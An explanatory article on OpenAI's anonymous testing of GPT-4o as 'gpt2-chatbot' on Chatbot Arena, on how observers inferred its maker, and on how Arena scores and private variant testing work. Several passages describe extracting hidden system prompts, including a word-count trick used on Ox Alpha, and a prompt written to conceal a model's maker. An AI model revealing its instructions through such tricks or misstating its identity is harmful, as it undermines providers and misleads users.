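# The gpt2-chatbot Episode: OpenAI's Anonymous Testing of GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena in 2024

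## What appeared on Chatbot Arena in April and May 2024

In late April 2024, a chatbot labelled "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models and vote for the better answer. It had no documentation and no known maker, and many people who tried it judged it about as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The site's operators removed it within days. Two models with similar names followed a week later. On 13 May, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and an OpenAI employee wrote that a version of it had been running on the site as one of the two later models.

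### The Arena and its leaderboard

Chatbot Arena (the Arena) was a by-product of Vicuna, a chatbot that Wei-Lin Chiang, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, built with some fellow students in early 2023. They made it by training Meta's LLaMA model further on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Chiang recalled in *In the Arena*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the hard part was showing that Vicuna was better than anyone else's chatbot. Stanford had a similar one, and Chiang told Quinn, in *In The Arena*, a profile published by one of the Arena's later investors, that the students wanted to prove theirs was better. They first had ChatGPT do the grading, but found that this lacked rigour and turned to human voters.

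The students worked under the name LMSYS, a research group that had started as a student club and had members at several universities. LMSYS's launch post of 3 May 2023, *Chatbot Arena*, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, with Vicuna first. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, according to the team's methods paper, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

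The votes come from battles, in which a visitor types any question and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a later study of Arena data, lists the four buttons that end it: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. The site, not the visitor, chooses the two models, and it favours pairs of similar strength because those take the most votes to tell apart. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention a model or its maker, since a voter who knows which model is which is no longer voting blind.

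The team uses the votes to compute an Arena score for each model. The score is much like a chess rating, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. The leaderboard ranks the models by score.

In direct chat, a visitor picks one model by name from a menu and talks to it, with no opponent and no vote. Another mode lets the visitor choose two models and see them side by side. Neither mode affects the ranking, which counts only votes cast while the names were hidden, but both still use computing power. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who ran the Arena with Chiang, told Latent Space that many people came only for direct chat because it gave them good models for free. He thought the expense was worthwhile because some of those visitors would go on to use battle mode.

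A provider (a company or group that supplies a model) can test two versions of its own chatbot on its customers, but it cannot include a competitor's model in that test, as the Arena could. In *ChatBotArena*, an essay written while the episode was still unfolding, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2024) argued that this comparison gave firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic early notice of where their customers might go next. He found the Arena less useful for improving a model, because a provider learned its rank but little about what to fix. For many companies, he thought, entering a model was closer to public relations than to research.

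The Arena did bring publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), though critical of the Arena, called it the "go-to leaderboard" for the most capable systems. In late March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 to take first place, which no other company's model had done in about a year, according to The Decoder. An updated GPT-4 then retook the lead, so OpenAI had only just regained first place when the unexplained chatbot appeared.

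### The first model

Nobody seems to have recorded exactly when gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena. Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024), published on 1 May, put its arrival roughly a week earlier. Futurism reported that word spread over the weekend of 27 and 28 April, and most accounts begin on Monday the 29th. The model may well have been in the menu for some days before anyone mentioned it.

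That Monday, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot* that anyone could select the model in direct chat, but that even basic facts about it, such as how much text it could take in at once, were missing. He found its answers comparable to those of GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest version of GPT-4, and sometimes better. He called the secrecy "both entertaining and infuriating". His best guess was that the model was a preview of something called GPT-4.5.

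The name also puzzled people. GPT-2 is an OpenAI model from 2019 that could continue a passage of text but was no use as an assistant. Some people took the name literally and supposed that someone had retrained the old model with newer methods, a theory that both OODA Loop and Tom's Guide's *What is GPT2?* passed on. Others noticed the missing hyphen and read "gpt2" as the start of a second series of GPT models. The hidden instructions that users coaxed out of the chatbot gave this reading slight support, since they included the line "Personality: v2". Lambert suspected that the reference to GPT-2 was more clever than informative.

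Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the same day, "i do have a soft spot for gpt2". According to Tom's Guide, the post first said "GPT-2", and Altman then edited it to match the spelling on the Arena. The edit suggests that he meant the chatbot and not OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2. But he did not say in the post that OpenAI had made the chatbot, and Reddit users kept arguing over whether it came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

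LMSYS explained a little more, also on Monday, in a reply reported by Gizmodo's *Powerful New Chatbot Disappears as Mysteriously as It Arrived*. It said it had partnered with several developers to let the public try new models, and that such models "won't be listed on the leaderboard until they go public". LMSYS (2024) already had a written policy that let providers test unreleased models anonymously.

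LMSYS removed the chatbot on Tuesday afternoon, 30 April. In a notice on X, quoted by Axios, LMSYS again cited the policy, gave "mistral-next" as an earlier example of the same arrangement, and attributed the removal to "unexpectedly high traffic & capacity limit". It called the removal temporary and told readers to watch for "broader releases", but did not name the developer.

The traffic explanation is believable. LMSYS told Lambert that the excitement brought in five to ten times the usual number of votes, and Angelopoulos later told Quinn that traffic went up tenfold and that many of the new users stayed. Neither figure is specific to 30 April, since Lambert's covers the whole period up to 8 May and Angelopoulos tied his to the model's release. But the first model was open to direct chat, so anyone who had read about it could use it without voting. A quota limited each person's use, but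 enough people arriving at once could still have exhausted the capacity of a site run by graduate students.

The next day, Wednesday 1 May, Altman told an audience at Harvard University that the mystery chatbot was not GPT-4.5. An OpenAI representative declined to tell Axios anything more. Altman's remark did not establish who had made the chatbot, but it proved accurate when OpenAI launched the model twelve days later as GPT-4o.

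### The two "good" chatbots

On Sunday 5 May Altman posted again, writing only "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". On Monday night two new models appeared on the Arena, named im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot and im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot.

The wording recalls an embarrassment for OpenAI's partner Microsoft. In February 2023 Microsoft was trying out Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, and screenshots of its stranger replies spread online. In one exchange, a user asked where to see a new film. Bing Chat's replies wrongly stated that the year was still 2022 and the film was not yet out. When the user objected, the replies became scolding: the user had "not been a good user", whereas "I have been a good Bing". The line became a standing joke among people who follow AI. Altman evidently had it in mind when he answered an X post reading "i'm a bad gpt4 chatbot" with "you-are-not-a-good-user".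 Analytics India Magazine recognised the Bing line and took it as a sign that the model came from either OpenAI or Microsoft.

Access to the models also changed. Gizmodo's *Powerful New Chatbot Mysteriously Returns in the Middle of the Night* reported that neither model was in the menu. Users could reach them only by starting a battle and being matched with one by chance. ZDNET's *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?* reported that it took five rounds for one of the two to appear, though its reporter could then keep talking to it.

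Whatever the reason for it, this arrangement would have suited both LMSYS and the provider. The site decides how often a model enters a battle, so curious visitors could no longer overload it. Visitors looking for the model also had to vote on other pairs, which gave LMSYS more of the votes it was short of. For the provider, battles offer a blind comparison with a rival, which direct chat does not. The comparisons were not fully blind here, because people were looking for these two models and sharing tips on how to recognise them.

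By 7 May it was nearly certain that OpenAI had made the models, because an error message from one of them had exposed details of OpenAI's own systems. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, treated the message as proof. He also described the original chatbot as having been renamed, which is a natural reading, but similar names do not show that the underlying model was the same.

Meanwhile, the press was waiting for a launch. Gizmodo relayed a report that OpenAI had planned an event for Thursday 9 May and might postpone it. On Friday 10 May, the company said it was not about to release GPT-5 or a search product, but speculation about the launch continued.

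### The launch of GPT-4o and what OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI presented GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") in a livestream on Monday 13 May. *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported that the company had combined text, images and voice, previously handled by separate models, in a single model that was faster and cheaper than its predecessor. The article also described the mysterious chatbot and Altman's "winking references" to it as part of the build-up.

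William Fedus, a researcher at OpenAI, confirmed on X the same day that the company had been testing "a version" of GPT-4o on the Arena as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. He also published a score for it.

His statement covers only one of the three names, though many people took a broader story from it. It also doesn't establish how close the tested version was to the public release of GPT-4o, since "a version" could mean the finished model or an earlier state of it. The technology news site Ars Technica went further and reported that all three chatbots had been versions of GPT-4o. That is the usual account today and is probably right, but the evidence is stronger for some names than for others.

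Altman posted the exact label im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot a day before the model appeared, so he either knew what was coming or helped choose the name. The model also ran at the same time as the one Fedus identified, under a matching label. OpenAI was therefore almost certainly involved, but this evidence does not show that the model was GPT-4o. Companies do test several candidates at once, and this one could have been a different variant of GPT-4o or, less likely, another model altogether.

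The original gpt2-chatbot is the least well documented of the three. LMSYS confirmed on 30 April that it was an unreleased model from a developer, but did not say which one. Long afterwards, Quinn wrote that OpenAI researchers had brought the Arena's founders a "mystery model" in the spring of 2024, and that it later turned out to be a prerelease. Quinn's profile draws on interviews with the founders, who were in a position to know. But it gives no label for the model and calls the eventual product "ChatGPT 4", apparently meaning GPT-4o, since GPT-4 had come out a year before. So OpenAI almost certainly made gpt2-chatbot, but the claim that it was an early GPT-4o rests mainly on Ars Technica's report and the similarity of the names.

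## How to work out who made an unnamed model

The people who tried gpt2-chatbot in April 2024 had no documentation, so they looked for clues to its maker in its answers. Most of these clues pointed to OpenAI, and as far as anyone can now tell, OpenAI did make it. But the clue that came closest to proof was accidental, and several others would have looked much the same if another company had built the model.

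### The chatbot's description of itself

When asked who had made it, the chatbot answered OpenAI. Andrew Gao, a Stanford student who posted about the model throughout the episode, got this answer too, but called it a "weak signal" in a post that VentureBeat quoted, because so many developers train their models on conversations with OpenAI's. A language model's only information about its origin comes from its training text and its instructions. If the training text includes enough conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, the model will tend to do the same. Vicuna, the students' chatbot that gave rise to the Arena, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT.

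Users got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the text that a provider or website places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The first sentence of the version Willison published identified the model as ChatGPT, "based on the GPT-4 architecture". The rest gave a knowledge cutoff of November 2023, the current date, a note that the model accepted image input, and "Personality: v2".

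A model can invent a plausible system prompt when a user asks for one. But this prompt included the date 29 April 2024, the day Willison wrote, which no model could have learned in training, so somebody had probably given it at least that line. If the real prompt also states that the model is ChatGPT from OpenAI, the first clue is weaker, because the same statement in the model's answers adds no evidence.

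Even a genuine system prompt can be untruthful, as Willison warned, because whoever controls the connection to the model can write anything in it. The prompt of a later anonymous model, Ox Alpha, was written to conceal its maker. It instructed the model to name "an undisclosed organization" as its developer and never to identify itself as any other model. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a post by the search-optimisation company DEJAN, describes how the company's staff extracted the prompt in August 2026. They asked how many words were in the previous message, and the model copied out the system prompt in its visible reasoning to count them.

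### Testing the tokenizer

A model's tokenizer is harder to disguise than its name. The tokenizer splits text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and gives the model a number for each one. It also turns the numbers the model produces back into text. A common word may be a single token and a rare one several. Developers tend to build their own vocabularies and keep them for years, and a system prompt cannot change them.

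Most vocabularies also contain special tokens that signal something to the software. OpenAI's models, for example, use an end-of-text marker for the end of a document. When a model produces this marker, the software treats the answer as finished. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a teaching guide, lists stopping abruptly at this marker among the odd behaviors that tokenizers cause.

An anonymous write-up on the text-sharing site Rentry turned the oddity into a test, which the programming site FavTutor (2024) reproduced. The tester inserted an @ into the marker, placed the altered marker between "Apple" and "Banana", and asked the chatbot to remove the @. The altered marker is ordinary text, so it reaches the model intact. If the original marker is a special token in the model's vocabulary, the model can produce that token when it removes the @, and the answer then stops or omits the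 marker. A model with an unrelated vocabulary would write the marker in ordinary characters and continue to "Banana". The answers from gpt2-chatbot stopped or omitted the marker, as GPT-4's did.

The write-up concluded that the chatbot used OpenAI's tokenizer, but the evidence does not quite establish this. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in a code library, tiktoken, so any developer can adopt one. Other companies' vocabularies also contain the same marker. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) found that it was a single token for two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4, while Meta's Llama 3 split it into seven. The test could therefore count against Llama 3 but not against every rival of OpenAI.

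It also didn't help tell OpenAI's models apart. Willison noted in an earlier post on tiktoken that GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo shared a tokenizer. GPT-2 had a different tokenizer but the same end-of-text marker.

### The rate-limit error

The Arena sent visitors' questions to commercial models through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. An API that receives too many requests rejects some of them and returns an error with the standard code 429. OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* shows that the company's version of this error usually includes the name of the requested model, the customer's organisation, the limit, and OpenAI's address for support.

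Around 7 May, Willison took a 429 error from im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot as proof that OpenAI had made the model, because the error message included details of OpenAI's API.

The error message is better evidence than the other clues because the model did not write it. Training and hidden instructions can shape anything in a model's answer, but a server sends an error like this without passing the question to the model. Another company could have faked OpenAI's error messages, but it would have had to plan a deception that few people would ever see. The much simpler explanation is that the Arena's requests were going to OpenAI.

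That settled who served the model but not which model it was, because OpenAI's API rejects excess requests the same way for old and new models. Any model name in the message would have been only the label OpenAI had chosen for the test.

A company may also serve a model that it didn't fully train itself. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples, and the results still run on OpenAI's servers. One theory in 2024 was that an outside group had made gpt2-chatbot this way. The error is compatible with that theory, but Altman publicly used one of the labels before it appeared on the Arena, which makes the theory hard to believe.

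### The rival theories

Most people who named a specific model guessed GPT-4.5. They saw signs that the model came from OpenAI, and its answers seemed better than GPT-4's, but not by enough for a new generation. Willison reasoned this way. The Rentry write-up, as quoted by FavTutor, described a larger improvement, comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but still favored GPT-4.5 over GPT-5 as the guess. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* (2024) cited the strong performance and the tokenizer clues as grounds for the theory, but noted that some testers found more invented facts in the model's answers than in GPT-4 Turbo's.

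People who thought the model was GPT-5 had much the same evidence but higher expectations. VentureBeat cited a contrary view from Joe Fox, an AI researcher who asks almost every new model the same business-planning questions and saw no great improvement over GPT-4 in this one.

The theory that the chatbot was a retrained GPT-2 rested mainly on its name. Some supporters added Q*, a rumoured OpenAI research project, to explain how such an old model could have become so good. The original GPT-2 could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, but users were having conversations several times that long with the chatbot. Supporters could reply that someone had altered the design, but the more it was altered, the less of GPT-2 would remain to identify.

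Another theory was that a little-known group had made the model to get attention. VentureBeat cited GPT-4chan as a precedent, a 2022 model by the researcher Yannic Kilcher, who had borrowed OpenAI's naming style without any connection to the company. This theory fits the self-description and the tokenizer test, since an outsider can copy both, but no simple version of it explains the 429 error.

The people who guessed GPT-4.5 were right that OpenAI had made the model and roughly right about how large an advance it was. Their mistake was to infer its name from its ability. OpenAI chooses what to call its models, so testing the answers could not have revealed the name "GPT-4o" before the company announced it.

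### Ox Alpha, a better-instrumented case

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through a single API. Unlike the Arena's web page, the API reports how many tokens each request used, which allows a far more precise tokenizer test than the end-of-text marker does.

davedean had explained the method in February, when an earlier anonymous model, Pony Alpha, was on the same service. Suppose that the prompt "Hello" registers as 2,014 tokens and "Hello elephant" as 2,018. Most of the total is hidden text that the tester cannot see, but the difference shows that the added word takes four tokens. The tester then runs the same strings through published tokenizers and looks for a match. Out of 17 strings, Pony Alpha's counts agreed with GLM-4's tokenizer on 16, with Qwen 2.5's on 11, and with those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama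 3 on 10 each. The only mismatch with GLM-4 was a row of emoji. davedean inferred that Pony Alpha was probably Zhipu's forthcoming GLM-5, and Zhipu later confirmed the connection.

The independent researcher Ben Davis compared the anonymous model Ox Alpha with GLM-5.3, a text-only model that Zhipu had released on 14 August. Across 25 different prompts, Ox Alpha's token count was always exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's, according to 李's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*.

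If two models share a tokenizer, the gap between their token counts should be constant. For any prompt x, the API reports T(x) + h, where T(x) is the number of tokens in the prompt and h is the number in the hidden text around it. T(x) is the same for both models, so subtracting one count from the other leaves only the difference in length between their hidden texts, which does not depend on the prompt. With different tokenizers, the gap would vary with the wording. The 75 extra tokens probably come from the system prompt that DEJAN extracted, which is 56 words long and would take up about that many tokens.

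The strength of the match depends on the prompts. Six of davedean's 17 strings, including a plain English sentence, gave the same token count under all four tokenizers, so matching on 25 such prompts would prove little. Long numbers, rare scripts and special tokens distinguish tokenizers much better. A 15-digit string took nine tokens with Pony Alpha and GLM-4, 15 with Qwen 2.5, and five with the other two.

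Davis also measured how many tokens the models converted video into. On four test clips, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as GLM-5V-Turbo, another Zhipu model. Both used about 147 tokens per second of video regardless of frame rate, and both responded to changes in resolution in the same way. The older GLM-4.6V did not match, nor did models from Xiaomi and Alibaba. Davis reasonably considered this his best evidence, since developers can sample and encode video in many ways and are unlikely to arrive at identical counts by chance. He was 99% confident that Ox Alpha belonged to Zhipu's GLM-5 series.

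Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that a competing analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models, and that by the weekend of 22 August people were losing confidence in every theory. Even with more prompts, Davis could not have ruled out that another company had used Zhipu's public tokenizer or further trained one of Zhipu's openly available models. Shared parts show a technical connection between models, but investigators still have to infer the maker from it.

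Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai, confirmed the inference on 27 August. Its announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), said that the new model had been "previewed as Ox Alpha".

However, Davis was wrong about Ox Alpha's size. It generated text at nearly the same speed as GLM-5V-Turbo, which has 744 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 40 billion of them for each token, so he supposed that it was about as large. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) gives the actual figures as 320 billion and 18 billion. Speed also depends on the hardware and the design, and the design had changed. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, the new model combines two efficient forms of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, in a way that GLM-5.2 did not. Davis could not have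 learned the model's size or design from the token counts, because a developer can use the same tokenizer with a model of any size or design.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Researchers have also tried to recognise models from their answers alone, which is closer to what Arena users had to do. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five well-known chat models and trained a classifier to tell them apart. On answers it had not seen, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers shuffled the words, so vocabulary provides much of the signal.

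That accuracy holds only when the true source is among the candidates. When the researchers left xAI's Grok out of the training and then tested the classifier on Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's. An unreleased model would also be missing from the training data, and gpt2-chatbot also attracted the label "ChatGPT". Gao's worry about contamination applies to style too. After Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

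*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested whether a model's answers reveal its family. Bruckner put ten trivial requests, such as naming a random number or a favourite colour, to 165 models on OpenRouter in four languages. Most models answered each request 30 times. Models favour certain answers even when asked to choose at random, and these preferences differ between models. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o mostly gave 42, 37 or 57, while Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time. Bruckner compared the distributions of answers and assigned each model to the family of the model with the most similar answers. This was right for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance, but the results varied by family. The method recognised 90% of the GPT models, but 30% of the models it labelled GPT belonged to other families, whereas all the models it labelled GLM were correctly identified.

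Later training can erase the resemblance. One Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 was closer to the Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, because their first visible word is not an immediate response.

On the same data, the error rate was much lower, 7.3%, for the narrower task of checking whether a model is the one its seller advertises. But that check requires a trusted copy for comparison, and the public has no such copy of an unreleased model. People trying to identify gpt2-chatbot could therefore have used only the family test, which has 1,200 questions in its full set. According to FavTutor, the Arena allowed each user eight messages a day, so they would have had to divide the questions among many users.

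## How to read an unnamed model's results

The rate-limit error showed that OpenAI was behind the chatbots, but not how good they were. People could judge that by trying the first model themselves and, from 13 May, by looking at scores computed from the Arena's votes.

### The informal trials

Andrew Gao, the Stanford student, reported that gpt2-chatbot had solved on its first attempt a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Other users posted programs it had written. Ars Technica's *Mysterious “gpt2-chatbot” AI model appears suddenly, confuses experts* (2024) quoted the AI developer Pietro Schirano, who said the model showed "incredible reasoning" and correctly answered notoriously hard questions.

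Ars Technica's own test went less well. The site asked the chatbot about Benj Edwards, its AI reporter, and found some mistakes in the answer and wording clumsier than GPT-4 Turbo's. The chatbot also did poorly when asked for five original dad jokes, and gave no decisive answer when asked whether the colour magenta would have that name if the town of Magenta didn't exist. Ars Technica concluded that the model was probably not GPT-5. Matt Shumer, who ran the AI writing company HyperWrite, thought it was "really good" but would be disappointing if it was GPT-4.5.

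These verdicts hardly contradict one another, because the testers tested different things. A question about one journalist tests memory for obscure facts, and how funny a joke is depends on taste. Well-known puzzles and past Olympiad problems have published solutions, which may have been in a model's training data. People are also more likely to post a startling answer than an ordinary one.

A careful tester would have asked each question several times, since a language model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. But the limit of eight messages a day made that difficult.

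### How votes become a score

The Arena avoids some of these problems because its voters ask thousands of different questions, and every valid vote counts, whether or not the answer was worth posting.

LMSYS turned votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The model rates each competitor's strength with a number, using the set of numbers that makes the actual votes most probable. LMSYS explained in a *Chatbot Arena* update that it had switched to this method in December 2023 because it gave steadier ratings than Elo, the chess system that adjusts ratings after every game. Many people, including LMSYS, kept calling the scores "Elo".

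If one model's score is d points above another's, the probability that it wins a battle between them is:

P = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

P is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 91%, or odds of ten to one, when the stronger model leads by 400 points. Because P depends only on the gap, adding 100 points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 1309 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

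On launch day, im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot had 1309 points, GPT-4 Turbo had 1253 and Claude 3 Opus had 1246, according to Ars Technica's *Before launching, GPT-4o broke records on chatbot leaderboard under a secret name* (2024). The new model's 56-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo means it would win about 58% of the battles between them in which voters picked a winner. Its 63-point lead over Claude 3 Opus means it would win about 59% of such battles against that model.

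That was a big lead for the top of the leaderboard, where GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were seven points apart, equivalent to 51 wins to 49. But voters would have preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer 42 times in 100.

A 58% win rate also helps explain why the informal trials disagreed. If a visitor used a day's eight messages to compare the new model with GPT-4 Turbo and picked a winner each time, the better model would come out ahead only 55% of the time. The two would tie 25% of the time, and the weaker model would come out ahead about 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the visitor would need about 300 comparisons, which would take more than five weeks.

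### Why the score later fell

The score of 1309 came from an internal LMSYS chart. That same day, LMSYS wrote that the public version, gpt-4o, had entered the Arena and would soon appear on the leaderboard. According to Synthedia's *Accolades for OpenAI's GPT-4o Are Rising*, it appeared there in first place but with a lower score. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *List of fresh gpt-4o benchmarks, please add*, one user complained of a "huge drop" from the figure in OpenAI's first announcement.

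LM Market Cap, a site that compiles data on AI models, lists gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the launch version, with an Arena score of 1286. The listing is undated, but the score is close to a figure from the Arena's own data. LLM Reference's *GPT-4o (05-13)* records that in October 2026 the model had 1291 points for creative writing alone, from 16,599 votes.

GPT-4o's score fell 23 points, from 1309 to 1286. Two models that far apart would split their battles about 53 to 47, so the fall is modest, though it equals two-fifths of GPT-4o's original lead. Part of the fall may come from the scale itself, since LMSYS recalculated all the scores together and they could shift as a group. Comparing GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo on the two dates would be a better test than comparing its two scores.

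Chance probably explains some of the fall but not all of it. *Multimodal Chatbot Arena* (Gonzalez, 2024) gave GPT-4o's score in image battles a margin of error of seven points either way, based on 3,878 votes. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with a quarter as many it would be about 14 points. Ars Technica did not report how many votes the 1309 was based on, but the Arena had been collecting one to two thousand votes a day early in 2024, according to the *Chatbot Arena* methods paper, and the excitement multiplied the traffic. So the model probably received at least a thousand votes in its week on the site.

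LMSYS also changed which votes it counted. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) reported on 20 May that LMSYS had thinned out the thousand or so most common prompts, mostly greetings such as "hello", which removed about 8.6% of all votes. This seems unlikely to have caused the drop. Almost any chatbot can answer a greeting, so removing those votes should tend to widen the gaps between models rather than narrow them.

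The remaining explanations are more plausible but harder to test. The released model may have differed slightly from the tested version. The voters may also have changed. Some people who visited in early May to find the mystery model may have recognised its style and voted for it for that reason.

### Whether GPT-4o won on style

Voters choose the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one. A model could therefore gain points by giving longer answers or using more headings and bullet points.

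LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) estimated the effects of length and formatting by adding them to the Bradley-Terry calculation. This separated their estimated effects from each model's score. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting.

The adjustment raised the launch version of GPT-4o from fifth place to second and lowered the smaller GPT-4o mini from sixth to eleventh. So the launch version does not seem to have owed its position to long or heavily formatted answers. LMSYS cautioned that the analysis could not fully separate style from quality, because a model that works through a problem step by step may give an answer that is both longer and better.

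Other evidence also suggests a real but modest advance. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o did slightly better on difficult English prompts than on English prompts in general. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives the model 128 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 126 for both OpenAI's April 2024 model and Anthropic's February model. That put GPT-4o first among the 56 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time. GPT-4o solved 51% of a set of hard mathematics problems, against 47% for the April model, but scored slightly lower than that model on a forecasting test.

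### Testing several variants and publishing the best

OpenAI almost certainly had more than one model on the Arena that spring. When a provider tests several variants and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high, even if every vote is honest.

Suppose a provider tests three equally good variants, and each one's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each score is right on average, but publishing only the highest favors the variant with the luckiest error. The highest of three such scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, so the published score would be about 8.5 points too high.

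This is far less than the 56-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo. Even the best of 50 equally good variants would score only about 22 points too high on average. OpenAI has not said how it chose which model to publish, but if it chose by score, selection could account for about a third of the later 23-point fall.

The error shrinks as voting continues, because the luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones. If half of a model's votes were cast after the choice, the expected excess is about half what it was when the choice was made.

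### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the Arena's reply

In April 2025 Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much providers gained from this practice. They collected about two million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers, but the Arena's published data seemed to leave out unreleased models. So from January to March 2025 they also ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day on the site and asked each hidden model who had made it.

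"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. These counts rely on the models' descriptions of themselves, which can be wrong. Some models that answered "ChatGPT" or "Google" were the Arena's own experimental routers, which pass questions on to other companies' models. But when Arena published a reply listing what it considered the paper's factual errors, it did not dispute the figure for Meta.

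The two sides disputed how many points a provider could gain from private testing. In the paper's original simulation, the gain could be 100 points or more. Arena objected that this number depended on how widely the simulated variants differed in strength, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A revised simulation showed a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, though a summary in the revised paper still mentions about 100 points from ten.

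The estimates are much closer for identical variants, where luck is the only difference. Singh and colleagues put the standard error of a score at about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000. They multiplied this by √(2 ln N) to get the expected gain from choosing the best of N variants, which is 17.7 points for 50 variants. That multiplier is an upper limit, and the exact average for 50 variants gives about 14 points. The Arena's analysis gave about 11 points for the same number of variants and votes, and this gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

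Most of the larger estimate comes from real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of 50 adds about 56 points if the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points. An exact calculation gives about 47, of which roughly 43 are a real advantage over the provider's average variant and only four are luck.

Arena argued that helping providers find their best model was good. For someone who only wants to know how strong the released model is, an error of four points hardly matters. But Singh and colleagues were also concerned with comparisons between companies. A provider that tests 50 variants can outrank a provider that enters only one, even if the second provider's models are better on average. Arena replied that its policy had been public all along and that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for.

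Singh and colleagues also ran trials on the Arena itself, using models from the AI company Cohere. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. It was right, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way and the gap was only 17. But this does not refute the paper's argument, because a provider that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of noise. The two versions of the larger model probably did differ in strength. Their margins also overlapped slightly, but a gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time between equally strong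 models.

Testing also gives a provider data, because every battle sends a real user's question to its servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that the two largest recipients had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data. To see how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena conversations and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data beat a Llama model of similar size 23.5% of the time, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time, a relative gain of 112%. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

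The Arena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged these answers, so the experiment could not show a 112% gain on the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the Arena's, but that match may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at the kind of question Arena users ask without becoming more knowledgeable in general.

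### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that appeared near the top of the leaderboard was not the version Meta released.

The leaderboard entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. The Arena wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so people could judge the answers themselves, and added the version that the public could download. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later acknowledged in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the released version lacked this tuning and so ranked "further down".

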